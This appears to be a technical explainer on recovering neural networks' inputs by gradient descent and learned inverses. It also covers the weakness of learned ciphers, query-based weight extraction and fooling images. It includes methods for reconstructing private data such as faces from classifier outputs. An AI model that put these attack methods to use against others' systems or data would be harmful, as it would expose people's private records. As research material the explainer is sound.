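# Recovering a neural network's inputs from its outputs by gradient descent, and why learned ciphers are weak

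## What inversion means and what a cipher must withstand

Inverting a neural network means finding an input that produces a given output. A network is a mathematical function built from multiplications, additions and a few simple curves. People train it by adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, in small steps until its outputs are close to the ones they want. Anyone who has the weights can use the same calculus to hold them fixed and adjust the input instead, which is called input-space gradient descent. Researchers have used this method to recover text given to a language model and to reconstruct images from a network's training set.

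The method also matters for secrecy, because people have trained networks to encrypt messages and have proposed using networks to scramble private records before handing them over. Attackers have broken most of these schemes, sometimes by inversion and often by other means. These failures don't follow simply from networks being differentiable, which means that calculus gives the slope of the output with respect to the input. Some differentiable functions discard most of their input, so they can't be inverted. Nor does being invertible make a cipher insecure, since every usable cipher must be invertible for the intended recipient to read the message.

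### The chain rule runs all the way to the input

A network is a function f(x; w), where x is the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and w is the set of all the weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) defines a network as a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a vector, and between layers a fixed nonlinear function σ acts on each number separately. The paper uses the ReLU for σ, max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

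Training needs a loss L, a single number for how far the output lies from a target y. The squared difference will do. The gradient of L is the list of its derivatives, one for each adjustable number, and gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from those numbers, over and over. Backpropagation is the bookkeeping that produces all the derivatives in one sweep from the output back to the first layer. For two layers the forward computation is

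z = A₁x + b₁,  h = σ(z),  f = A₂h + b₂,  L = ‖f − y‖²

and the backward sweep, with ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry and ᵀ for the transpose of a matrix, is

e₂ = ∂L/∂f = 2(f − y)

e₁ = ∂L/∂z = (A₂ᵀe₂) ⊙ σ′(z)

∂L/∂A₂ = e₂hᵀ,  ∂L/∂A₁ = e₁xᵀ

∂L/∂x = A₁ᵀe₁

The first two lines carry the error backwards through the network, and the third turns it into derivatives for the weight matrices. Ordinary training stops there because it adjusts only the weights. The fourth line multiplies e₁ by one more matrix to get the derivative with respect to the input. This step requires A₁, and computing e₁ requires A₂, so an attacker who lacks the weights can't evaluate these formulas.

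The simplest case is f(x; w) = wx with w = 3 and a target of 12. The squared error is L = (3x − 12)², so ∂L/∂x = 2(3x − 12)·3. Gradient descent starts at x = 1, where the derivative is −54, and subtracts 0.05 times the derivative at each step. This moves x to 3.7, then 3.97, and x keeps approaching 4. The method finds the input without dividing 12 by 3, so it is attractive for networks with millions of weights, where no formula for the inverse is available.

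### Preimages, and the one input that someone really used

A preimage of an output is any input that the function maps to it. The original input is the one that produced the observed output. For example, if f(x) = x² and the observed output is 9, both 3 and −3 are preimages. If the original input was −3, nobody can recover its sign from the output alone. A function is injective if it never maps two different inputs to the same output. f(x) = 2x + 1 is injective, so the only preimage of an observed output is the original input.

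Gradient descent searches for a preimage, meaning any input that produces the given output. Suppose a network adds its two inputs, f = x₁ + x₂, and someone feeds in (3, 7), which gives 10. The derivative of the squared loss is 2(x₁ + x₂ − 10) for both inputs, so both move by the same amount at each step and the difference between them never changes. Starting from (0, 0), the descent ends at (5, 5). Starting from (4, 0), it ends at (7, 3). Both results have zero loss, but neither is the original input.

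Carlini and colleagues point out that a typical network takes in something large, such as an image, and returns something small, such as one probability, so we should expect many inputs to share an output. Some of their test networks reduce 784 input values to a single number.

An output with many preimages can still reveal some or all of the input. If the attacker knows that both inputs in the adding example are whole numbers from 0 to 9, an output of 18 leaves only (9, 9). Such an assumption about what inputs look like is called a prior, and a good prior can cut an infinite set of preimages down to one. A function can also discard half of its input and output the other half unchanged.

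Cryptographers want inversion to be difficult in a different sense. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, call a function f one-way if f(x) is easy to compute for any x, but for almost every output y it is computationally infeasible to find any x with f(x) = y. They distinguish this from the textbook sense of "noninvertible", in which an output has several preimages. Extra preimages may make the attacker's job easier, since the attacker needs to find only one. Their extreme case is a constant function, for which every input is a preimage of the output.

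A function can be injective and still hard to invert, as with Diffie and Hellman's main candidate for a one-way function. It maps X to the remainder of α^X after division by q, where q is a prime and α is a suitable base. With q = 7 and α = 3, the inputs 1 to 6 give 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. Each output appears once, but their order doesn't help recover the input. For q close to 2²⁰⁰, they estimated that computing the output would take at most 400 multiplications, while recovering X would take about 2¹⁰⁰ operations, or roughly 10³⁰. The second figure assumed that the best algorithm known in 1976 was close to optimal, which they had not proved. Gradient descent also has no slope to follow, because the inputs are whole numbers and neighbouring inputs usually give outputs that are far apart.

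### What a cipher must do

Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* defines a cipher as a family of reversible transformations, one for each possible key. The sender and receiver agree on a key in advance. The sender applies that key's transformation to the message (the plaintext) to produce the ciphertext, and the receiver reverses it. An eavesdropper sees the ciphertext but doesn't know which transformation was used. According to Shannon, the secrecy comes only from the existence of the other possible keys.

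The standard assumption is that the eavesdropper knows everything about the cipher except the key. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers, the second of which was that the enemy could steal the system without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern reading, that security must depend only on the choice of key and that everything else, including the algorithm, should be treated as public. Shannon's version is "the enemy knows the system". He conceded that this is pessimistic but defended it as realistic in the long run, since one must expect any system to be found out eventually. A designer who trains a cipher and ships it in an app should therefore assume that someone will extract the weights.

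Diffie and Hellman grade attacks by what the attacker has besides the system:

- In a ciphertext-only attack, the attacker has intercepted ciphertext and some knowledge of what messages look like. They consider a cipher that falls to this totally insecure.
- In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker also has a good supply of plaintexts with their ciphertexts. This happens often enough, for instance when a company sends a press release in encrypted form and later publishes it, that a cipher must resist it to count as secure.
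- In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can have any messages encrypted and inspect the results. Military aircraft once faced a version of this: an enemy radar could send challenges to a plane's friend-or-foe system and collect the encrypted replies.

Shannon worked through a ciphertext-only attack on the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same secret amount. The cipher has 26 keys, so any ciphertext has 26 candidate messages. He took English text beginning "creases to" and computed how probable each candidate was, using English letter frequencies as his only prior knowledge of the message. After three intercepted letters, four candidates were still fairly likely. After four letters, two were, and after five, only the right one was.

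Preventing recovery of the message is still too weak a requirement. A cipher that hid everything except whether the first word was "yes" would be useless for many purposes. The modern definition is therefore based on a game. In Bellare's lecture slides, the adversary submits pairs of messages of equal length, always receives the encryption of the left message or always that of the right one, and has to say which. (The lengths must match because encryption doesn't hide length.) In the general form of such definitions given by Shoup (2004), every efficient adversary's chance of success must stay very close to a target value, which is 1/2 in this game because blind guessing succeeds half the time. The excess over 1/2 is the adversary's advantage.

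An adversary can win this game against many designs without computing a gradient. Suppose a network always turns the same message into the same ciphertext under the same key. The adversary submits the pair (a, b) and then the pair (a, c). If the two ciphertexts match, the left message was encrypted each time, and otherwise the right one was, so the adversary always wins. A cipher that reuses its key must therefore mix a fresh value into each encryption, which a plain feed-forward network doesn't do unless its designer adds one.

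The one-time pad, at the other extreme, combines the message with a random key of the same length that the parties never use again. For bits, the combination is XOR, in which a key bit of 1 flips the message bit and a key bit of 0 leaves it unchanged. Shannon gives the smallest example, with only two possible messages, "yes" and "no". Key A turns "yes" into 0 and "no" into 1, and key B does the reverse. If both keys are equally likely, intercepting a 0 doesn't change the odds that the message is "yes". Shannon called this perfect secrecy and proved that it requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages, which is why it is rarely practical.

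No amount of computation breaks the one-time pad, because the ciphertext fits every message equally well. Most ciphers in use are weaker. Their ciphertexts contain enough information to determine the message and the key, and they are secure only because working these out would take too much computation.

### Where the secret sits

Whether input-space gradient descent is the right tool depends on what the attacker already has. An attacker with white-box access has the network's weights, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. The secret in a neural encoding can be in one of three places, and each leaves the attacker with a different unknown. In the table, p is a plaintext, c a ciphertext and k a key.

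| Arrangement | Function | What the attacker holds | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | y = f(x; w) | w and y | x |
| Key as a second input | c = f(p, k; w) | w and c, perhaps pairs (p, c) | p and k together; k alone where p is known |
| Secret weights | c = f(p; w) | c, with pairs (p, c) or the right to make queries | w first, then p |

Suppose a hospital runs its scans through a published network f and shares only the outputs. In Shannon's terms this is a cipher with one key, and he wrote that such a system has no secrecy because the attacker can apply the inverse. He assumed that the inverse is available. If f is one-way, the attacker may be unable to compute it. Diffie and Hellman describe a login system that relies on this, in which a computer stores f(password) instead of the password, with f public, and checks each login by computing f again. But an attacker can still test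 guesses. One who suspects that the scan is among a thousand candidates can encode them all and compare the results with the shared output, so a keyless deterministic encoding always fails the two-message game. If f is a smooth network with published weights, the attacker can also compute the derivative ∂L/∂x needed for gradient descent on the input.

**A key as a second input.** Abadi and Andersen (2016), in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, built a learned cipher. Their encrypting network, Alice, takes 16, 32 or 64 bits of plaintext and a key of the same length, and outputs that many real numbers between −1 and 1. A decrypting network, Bob, receives the ciphertext and the key, while an eavesdropping network, Eve, receives only the ciphertext. The weights are separate from the key, so by Kerckhoffs's principle we should assume they are public.

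An attacker with one ciphertext can run gradient descent on the plaintext p and key k jointly and may well find a pair that fits, but that pair can be worthless. If Alice's network had learned a one-time pad, every plaintext would fit with some key. If the parties reuse a key and the attacker knows some plaintexts, p is fixed, only k is free, and each additional plaintext-ciphertext pair narrows it down. Diffie and Hellman observed that in a cipher that resists known-plaintext attack, the map from key to ciphertext, with the plaintext held fixed, must be a one-way function. For a neural cipher, we should therefore test how easily gradient descent on the key input can recover the key. Abadi and Andersen assumed a fresh key for every message, which rules out this attack without making the network any stronger.

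**Secret weights.** Here the designer keeps the whole network private and treats w as the key. Carlini and colleagues compare a network and its weights to a cipher and its key, and conclude that stealing a network through queries amounts to a chosen-plaintext attack on an unusual cipher. The attacker can't compute ∂L/∂x without the weights. But networks are trained on pairs of inputs and outputs, so a known-plaintext attack can be ordinary supervised learning, with the gradient taken with respect to w. The attacker can also use the pairs to train a learned inverse, a second network that maps outputs back to inputs.

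Carlini and colleagues went beyond imitating a network's outputs and recovered its weights. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its slope changes where one of its units switches between zero and positive. By querying around those points, they worked out the weights layer by layer. They copied a network of about 100,000 weights, trained to read handwritten digits, using 2^21.5 queries (about three million) and less than an hour. The copy agreed with the original to within 2⁻²⁵ on every input. The attack needs the architecture, full-precision outputs and freedom to submit any input, and the networks were tiny by current standards, so the result doesn't show that every private network can be copied this way. Still, people usually train networks for accuracy and don't design them to resist chosen-plaintext attack, which cryptographers spent decades learning to do.

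Once the weights leak, the attacker has white-box access and the problem becomes the keyless one. Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that keys be easy to change. If the key is a network, replacing it means training a new one and secretly delivering it to everyone who needs to read the messages, whereas an ordinary key can be replaced by picking another random number.

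## How to run gradient descent on a network's input

Input-space gradient descent dates from about when backpropagation became popular. Williams (1986), in *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, tried it on a small network that turned spellings into sounds. By searching over the network's input, he could guess spellings from sounds. He presented the sounds one at a time, so the program had to revise its guess after each one. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, worked out the method for any continuous multilayer network. They noted that the answer isn't unique and depends on where the search starts.

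### The procedure

1. Choose what to match. The target y can be the network's final output or the numbers at any inner layer, provided the attacker has them. For an inner layer, f stands for the part of the network up to that layer.
2. Write the objective, E(x) = d(f(x), y) + λR(x). Here d measures the distance between the current output and the target. R is the prior, a number that grows as x looks less like a plausible input, and λ sets how much the prior counts.
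3. Choose a starting input, usually zeros or random noise.
4. Run the network forward on x and backpropagate to get ∂E/∂x, with the weights fixed.
5. Subtract η ∂E/∂x from x, where η is the step size. Go back to step 4 until E stops falling.
6. Repeat the search from other starting inputs and keep every answer.
7. Verify. Put the answer into the form of a real input, for instance by rounding pixels to whole numbers from 0 to 255. Then run it through the network once more and compare the output with y, leaving out the prior.

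If d is the squared distance, it contributes 2Jᵀ(f(x) − y) to the gradient in step 4, where J is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Backpropagation computes this product directly, so the program doesn't have to build J. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) uses the same kind of gradient on medical images to move one image's representation towards another's.

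### An example with two inputs

In this example, the network is f(x) = (tanh(x₁ + x₂), tanh(x₁ − x₂)), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The input is (0.5, 0.2), but the attacker sees only the output, about (0.604, 0.291). The attacker starts with a guess of (0, 0) and uses a step size of 0.5. The loss L is half the squared distance between the network's output for the guess and the observed output, with no prior.

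Let r₁ and r₂ be the errors in the two outputs (current value minus target), and s₁ and s₂ the slopes of the two tanh curves at the current point. The slope of tanh at z is 1 − tanh²(z). The chain rule gives

∂L/∂x₁ = r₁s₁ + r₂s₂,  ∂L/∂x₂ = r₁s₁ − r₂s₂

At (0, 0) both outputs are 0 and both slopes are 1. The errors are −0.604 and −0.291, so the derivatives are about −0.896 and −0.313. Subtracting half of each moves the input to (0.448, 0.157). There the errors are −0.064 and −0.008. The slopes are 0.708 and 0.920, so the derivatives are −0.053 and −0.038. Two more steps give the last two rows of the table.

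| Step | Input | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.225 |
| 1 | (0.448, 0.157) | (0.540, 0.283) | 0.0021 |
| 2 | (0.474, 0.176) | (0.572, 0.290) | 0.00054 |
| 3 | (0.486, 0.186) | (0.586, 0.291) | 0.00016 |

The first step removes most of the error, and then progress slows because the gradient shrinks along with the error. Near the solution, each step reduces the error in x₁ + x₂ to about 60% of its previous value. The search approaches the original input because this f is injective. Since tanh is strictly increasing, the two outputs determine the sum and difference of the inputs, and therefore the inputs themselves.

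### What to match, and how to measure the distance

Squared distance is the usual choice for d because it is smooth and its gradient is proportional to the error. Mahendran and Vedaldi brought the method to modern image networks in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014). They divide the squared distance by the squared length of the target. A perfect match still scores 0, and a good one scores below 1 at any layer, which makes λ easier to choose.

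*Hypersolid* (2026) instead uses cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors. This suits embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise an input) whose meaning depends on their direction. But an attacker who has the whole embedding also knows its length, which cosine distance ignores.

For class probabilities, comparing logarithms works better than comparing the probabilities directly. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, which exponentiates the class scores and scales the results to sum to 1, so most of the probabilities are tiny. If one of them rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the squared distance changes by less than a millionth, but the logarithm changes by 2.3. The tiny values are worth matching. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, reconstructed photographs from a classifier's 1,000 class scores and found that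 most of the information was in the scores of the unlikely classes, with the five largest scores contributing little to the picture.

Taking logarithms of the softmax outputs recovers the class scores up to a constant. *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (Yang, Chang and Liang, 2019) and *Inverting Neural Networks* (Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues, 2026) both do this.

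### Priors for images

A network trained to recognise objects can ignore a lot of fine detail, so pixel noise that no camera would record may match the target as well as a photograph does. The prior is there to steer the search away from such noise.

Mahendran and Vedaldi use two penalties. One adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values, measured from their mean, so doubling a value multiplies its cost by 64. This keeps pixels within a normal range. The other is total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

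R(x) = Σ ((right neighbour − pixel)² + (lower neighbour − pixel)²)^(β/2)

The exponent β controls how the penalty treats edges. In a single row of pixels, a sudden jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty whether β is 1 or 2. Spreading the same rise over four equal steps still adds 1 with β = 1, but only 0.25 with β = 2. With β = 1, the reconstructions had isolated spikes. Mahendran and Vedaldi set β to 2 to remove the spikes and accepted blurrier edges as a result.

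They also needed more smoothing for deeper layers, so they raised λ for total variation from 0.5 in the early layers to 50 in the last ones, judging partly by how the pictures looked. An attacker can also judge the pictures by eye, since you can recognize noise without seeing the original.

*Hypersolid* combines total variation with two other techniques. It starts with a 28 × 28 pixel image and enlarges it in stages to 224 × 224, so the search finds the coarse layout before the detail. It also shifts the image at random by up to 32 pixels, which favours patterns that still match after a shift.

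A generator is a stronger kind of prior. The program adjusts the settings θ of a second network g, which outputs an image, instead of adjusting pixels directly. It minimises d(f(g(θ)), y) over θ, so the search can reach only images that g can produce. In Deep Image Prior, g is an untrained convolutional network with a fixed noise input, and θ is its weights. This works because convolutional networks produce smooth, picture-like images more readily than noise.

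*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) uses Deep Image Prior to invert the summary vector of a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) run Deep Image Prior for 10,000 steps per image. They avoid generators trained on photographs because these can add content from their training data to the reconstruction. If an attack on a face encoder uses a generator trained on faces, a sharp, realistic face is therefore evidence of a privacy leak only if it matches the original.

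Any prior also pulls the answer slightly off the target. For the network that adds its two inputs, with an observed output of 10, adding the penalty 0.01(x₁² + x₂²) to the squared error makes the search end at (4.975, 4.975) from every starting point, where the output is 9.95. Increasing λ, which is 0.01 here, moves the output further from 10, so people usually try several values.

### Taking better steps

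A step size that is too large can ruin a search by itself. With a step size of 5 in the two-variable example, the first step from (0, 0) lands near (4.48, 1.57), where the loss is 0.325, higher than at the start. The first tanh curve is almost flat there, with a slope of about 0.00002, so the search can hardly bring x₁ + x₂ back down.

Small steps are safer but slower, and momentum recovers some of the speed. The program keeps a velocity v, updates it with v ← 0.9v − η ∂E/∂x and adds v to the input. If the gradient stays the same, v builds up to ten times a single step, and if the gradient keeps changing sign, the contributions largely cancel. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a few hundred iterations like this and then cut the step size tenfold until the search converged.

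Adam, now the common choice, also divides each coordinate's step by the typical recent size of its gradient, so pixels with very small gradients still change at a useful rate. Onoo and colleagues use AdamW, a variant that also slightly shrinks the values being optimized at each step. Even with AdamW, they needed about 20 minutes on one graphics processor to run ten reconstructions of one image in parallel.

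Root-finding methods need far fewer steps because they use the whole Jacobian. Newton's method treats the network as linear near the current input x and solves Jδ = y − f(x) for the change δ that should remove the error. In the two-variable example, its first step happens to be the same as gradient descent's. The second step reaches (0.498, 0.198), and the third recovers the original input to four decimal places.

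J can be very large. Mahendran and Vedaldi's network takes 227 × 227 colour pixels and returns 1,000 scores, so J has about 155 million entries, and backpropagation needs a separate sweep for each of its 1,000 rows. For a digit classifier, J has only ten rows. Pattichis and colleagues start from a random image and run up to 30 iterations of the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, a damped version of Newton's method that takes shorter steps when the linear estimate is poor. They tested it on two vision transformers that classify handwritten digits.

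### Solving backwards, layer by layer

If every layer is simple enough to undo, algebra can replace gradient descent. Pattichis and colleagues do this for networks made of linear layers, injective activation functions (the σ between layers) and a final softmax. They start from the desired probabilities, undo the softmax with logarithms, then undo each activation function and linear layer in turn until they reach the input.

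When a linear layer has more inputs than outputs, as in the adding network, many different inputs give the same output. The layer's pseudoinverse, the standard substitute when a matrix has no true inverse, turns an output of 10 into (5, 5). Adding any multiple of (1, −1) leaves the output at 10, and the set of all such changes is called the null space. Rossen (1990), in *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks*, had already derived an inverse for a whole network that, like (5, 5) here, contains no null-space part. Pattichis and colleagues instead add a random null-space vector at every layer, so each run gives a different input, and then check the result with a forward pass.

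Both methods produced images for which the networks gave the chosen digit a probability of at least 0.9 and each other digit at most 0.1. With a one-layer network, the images looked somewhat like digits. With two or more layers, and with the transformers, they looked like random noise.

In practice, the backward method finds only some of the possible inputs for a given output, despite the paper's claim that it generates all of them. It discards very small factors in the weight matrices to keep the arithmetic stable, draws its null-space noise from a narrow range, and returns an error when a value grows too large to undo. It also can't handle ReLU yet, because ReLU isn't injective.

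A single backpropagation pass usually won't recover the input. It multiplies by Jᵀ, the transpose of the network's Jacobian, which is generally not the inverse of J. The result shows how the error would change with the input, and can look nothing like the input itself. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) measured this on a vision transformer with 185 photographs of pets. The raw backpropagated signal had a correlation of −0.038 with the original photographs. Trained corrections between the layers raised the correlation to 0.217, which is still weak.

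Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, corrects the signal in a similar way. At each chosen layer, he multiplies the signal by a matrix fitted beforehand on sample inputs, so that the result approximates the layer's actual values. A second fitted matrix removes part of the remaining error. A new input then needs one backward pass and no search. But the method evaluates its derivatives at the original input, so the user must already have that input. It can help a network's owner see what a layer responds to, but it isn't an attack on someone else's data.

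### Training a second network to do the inversion

A learned inverse avoids the search. Training one requires only input–output pairs, so it works with black-box access and even when f isn't differentiable. Dosovitskiy and Brox used one on local binary patterns, an image descriptor built from yes-or-no comparisons of neighbouring pixels, which gradient descent can't invert directly. Their trained inverse took about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with the 6 seconds that Mahendran and Vedaldi reported for gradient descent.

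The drawback of a learned inverse is that it tends to return averages. Squared error trains the network to predict the mean of all the inputs that could have produced an output. Suppose that f(x) = x² and that 3 and −3 are equally common in the samples. For an output of 9, the best prediction under squared error is 0, which isn't a preimage of 9. With images, the averaging appears as blur. The blur is still informative, since the parts of the picture that stay sharp are those that the output and the prior together determine.

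Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019) avoid the averaging in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* by training a model that gives a probability distribution over inputs, so they can draw several samples for the same output and see how much they vary. For a small image classifier, samples from the first layer were almost indistinguishable from the original pictures. Samples from a later, fully connected layer varied much more but kept the colours and general structure of objects.

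A learned inverse also depends on having suitable training samples. Yang and colleagues attacked a classifier that recognised 530 people, using it only as a black box. They trained the inverse on photographs of celebrities who were not among the 530, and it still reconstructed recognisable faces. When they trained it on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and ships, the reconstructions were poor. An attacker therefore needs to know roughly what kind of data the classifier takes, which is usually easy to guess.

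They also considered a service that releases only its highest scores. When they trained the inverse on scores cut down in the same way, ten of the 530 scores were enough to reconstruct a recognisable face. One reconstruction showed the right person facing forwards, although the true photograph was a side view.

### What came back from each layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi used a copy of AlexNet nearly identical to the one Dosovitskiy and Brox used. AlexNet is the 2012 network that made deep learning popular for images, and it takes about 155,000 numbers as input. The table uses Mahendran and Vedaldi's match error, which is the distance between the reconstruction's code and the target code, divided by the typical distance between the codes of two different photographs.

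| Point in the network | Size of the code | Match error | Gradient descent returned | Learned inverse returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first convolutional block | 69,984 | 20.3% | Nearly the original photograph | Nearly the original photograph |
| After the last convolutional block | 9,216 | 19.0% | A fuzzier but faithful picture | A similar picture without fine detail |
| First fully connected layer | 4,096 | 18.7% | Similar parts in a different arrangement | A blurred picture with the right colours and rough positions |
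| Final class scores | 1,000 | 8.5% | Several copies of the object at different places and sizes | A blurred picture with the right colours and rough positions |

The picture least like the original has the lowest match error. The search has to match only 1,000 numbers, and many different pictures can do so very closely. The starting point and the prior determine which one the search returns.

For the deep layers, gradient descent gave sharper pictures than the learned inverse but lost the colours and positions, which the learned inverse kept. The code must therefore have contained that information, even though gradient descent with a smoothing penalty didn't recover it.

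The learned inverse can guess colours. When Dosovitskiy and Brox gave it features computed from black-and-white pictures, it coloured grass green and the sky blue, and sometimes got a colour wrong. To test whether it could also recover the true colour, they changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to green and then to blue. They found that the inverse could recover the colour precisely from the class scores alone, which a guess based on typical apple colours wouldn't do for a blue apple.

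### How failures show

The loss may get stuck well above zero. In the two-variable example, a search that starts at (5, 5) soon stops near (5.15, 4.85) with a loss of about 0.078, although an exact preimage exists. At the stopping point, x₁ + x₂ is about 10 and the first tanh curve has a slope of about 0.00000001, so the gradient has practically vanished. Restarting nearer zero fixes this. No restart would help if the target were (1.2, 0), because tanh never reaches 1.2. If every start gets stuck, the attacker should check that the target is reachable, and then try a smaller step or a weaker prior.

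A stuck search is only weak evidence that the input can't be recovered from the output, partly because an encoding can have misleading gradients and still be easy to invert by other means. Recovery can be good even when the loss can't reach zero. Onoo and colleagues added random noise to the inner values of VGG19, an older image network, and inverted the result. For the early layers, the recovered images stayed very close to the originals even when the noise had about ten times the variance of the values. These layers hold many more numbers than the image has pixels, so the noise largely averages out. In the last group of layers, recovery broke down with much less noise.

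Different starting points may also give different answers with equally low losses, which means the output has several preimages or near-preimages. Mahendran and Vedaldi recovered five different pictures from one set of 1,000 class scores. Shu ran gradient descent from three random starts and matched the target about equally well each time, but the images were only weakly related to the original. Features that appear in every answer are more likely to belong to the true input than features that appear in only one.

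Agreement between starts can also mislead, because the prior can cause it. With the penalty on the adding network, every start led to (4.975, 4.975), although the original input was (3, 7). An attacker who wants to know what the output itself determines should vary the prior as well as the start. Starting from real examples has the same weakness. Pattichis and colleagues say that their earlier methods, one of which began its search from training images, returned images close to the training set.

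In the third kind of failure, the loss is low but the input is meaningless. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the smoothing penalty a hundredfold for the final class scores, the average match error fell from 8.5% to 5.3%. With a much weaker penalty, the pictures barely resembled natural images. The forward pass in step 7 doesn't catch this failure because it only checks that the input is a preimage.

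A designer who is testing an encoding has the originals and should compare the reconstructions with them directly, because a reconstruction that matches the target code more closely isn't always closer to the original. Mahendran and Vedaldi used gradient descent to invert HOG, a hand-designed descriptor that records the directions of edges. Their reconstructions matched the target code with an error of 28%, against 66% for an earlier method called HOGgle. Dosovitskiy and Brox later compared the pictures themselves with the originals. Gradient descent had an error of 0.63 and HOGgle 0.61, so the closer code match had not made the pictures more accurate. The learned inverse that Dosovitskiy and Brox trained had an error of 0.24.

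A reconstruction method doesn't suit every network. Onoo and colleagues used Deep Image Prior on VGG19 and on two families of vision transformers, DINOv2 and CLIP. With CLIP the results were unstable, and many reconstructions came out as a single flat colour. But the same method recovered other images accurately from CLIP's lower layers, so a blank reconstruction doesn't prove that the information was lost.

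## Activation maximisation and inputs that match without being the original

Gradient descent can also produce inputs that nobody ever used. In activation maximisation, the program picks one number in the network, such as the score for "dog" or the value of a single neuron, and changes the input to make that number as large as possible. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the method its name. They wanted to see what individual neurons respond to, and wrote the problem as

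x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where h(x) is the neuron's value and ρ is a fixed length for the input vector. The loop is the one from the previous section, except that the program adds a multiple of ∂h/∂x instead of subtracting it. Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels and rescaled the image after every step to the average length of a training example.

Activation maximisation may have no solution unless the length of the input vector x is limited. A first-layer neuron computes w·x + b before its nonlinearity, so making x longer in the direction of w increases this value without bound. If the length is fixed, the best x is a positive multiple of w, and the search returns a picture of the neuron's weights.

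Unlike a preimage search, activation maximisation increases one output without a target value and without constraining the others, so it often pushes that output to values that no real image produces.

### With one output, a whole line of inputs fits

Suppose the attacker in the earlier two-input example sees only the first output, so f(x) = tanh(x₁ + x₂). The original input is still (0.5, 0.2), and the observed output is about 0.604. Every point with x₁ + x₂ = 0.7 now gives exactly the same output, including (0.7, 0) and (100, −99.3).

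As with the adding network in the first section, each step adds the same amount to both inputs. With a step size of 0.5, the search goes from (0, 0) to (0.302, 0.302), (0.325, 0.325) and (0.336, 0.336), approaching (0.35, 0.35). The loss falls towards zero, as it would in a successful recovery. To reach (0.5, 0.2), the attacker would have to start from a point where x₁ exceeds x₂ by exactly 0.3, but the attacker cannot work out that difference from the output.

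Activation maximisation on the same function returns yet another input. If ρ is the length of the original input, about 0.539, the search ends at (0.381, 0.381), where the output is 0.642. The search never uses the observed output of 0.604, so it would return the same point for any original input of that length.

Image classifiers constrain their inputs much less than this. The copy of AlexNet in the previous section takes 154,587 numbers and returns 1,000 scores. To a first approximation, a tiny change to the pixels leaves every score the same if it satisfies 1,000 linear equations, so the image can change in at least 153,587 independent directions. An attacker who learns only the winning class has even less information, at most about ten bits, because there are 1,000 classes.

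Counting doesn't prove that the photograph is unrecoverable, because most of these changes produce images that a good prior would exclude.

### High scores for noise

Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting inputs for each neuron, and most led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because a third-layer neuron is a complicated function that could easily have many separate peaks. But their networks were small and trained only on handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of photographs.

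Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a classifier with 1,000 classes. They replaced the fixed length with a penalty:

maximise S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

S_c(I) is the score for class c, before the softmax, when the input is image I. Simonyan and colleagues avoided the softmax probability because the search can raise it by lowering the scores of other classes. The resulting pictures each mixed different aspects of a class. They said that such a picture depicts the network's notion of a class and isn't specific to any one image.

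A high score doesn't require even that much resemblance. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran a similar gradient search on AlexNet until the probability of the chosen class reached 99.99%. People couldn't recognise most of the resulting images. Adding penalties made the images more recognisable but slightly lowered the probabilities.

They also produced such images without gradients, using an evolutionary algorithm that mutates images at random and keeps those with higher scores. In fewer than 50 generations, it produced unrecognisable images that a digit classifier labelled as each of the ten digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with images mutated pixel by pixel. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across its classes was about 22%. When the algorithm evolved regular patterns instead, the median reached 88% after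 5,000 generations. An attacker who can only submit images and read the scores may therefore be able to produce such images, so withholding the weights isn't a complete defence.

Their leading explanation is that a classifier divides the whole space of possible images among its classes. The region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the part occupied by pictures of starfish, and a search can end up deep inside the part that contains no such pictures. To be classified as a starfish, an image needs only features that distinguish starfish from the other classes, such as orange shapes on blue.

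Nguyen and colleagues added the fooling images to the training set as an extra class, which helped with the large image classifier but not the digit classifier. For the large classifier, the median confidence for newly evolved fooling images fell from 88% to 12%. For the digit classifier, new fooling images still reached 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining.

High accuracy doesn't prevent the problem either. Pattichis and colleagues inverted two digit-reading transformers in 2026, one 95.7% accurate and the other 99.8%, and the inputs they found for the more accurate one looked even more random. They compared only two networks, by eye and on an easy task, but the result shows that the problem also occurs in networks newer than AlexNet.

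### Feature visualisation and how far to trust it

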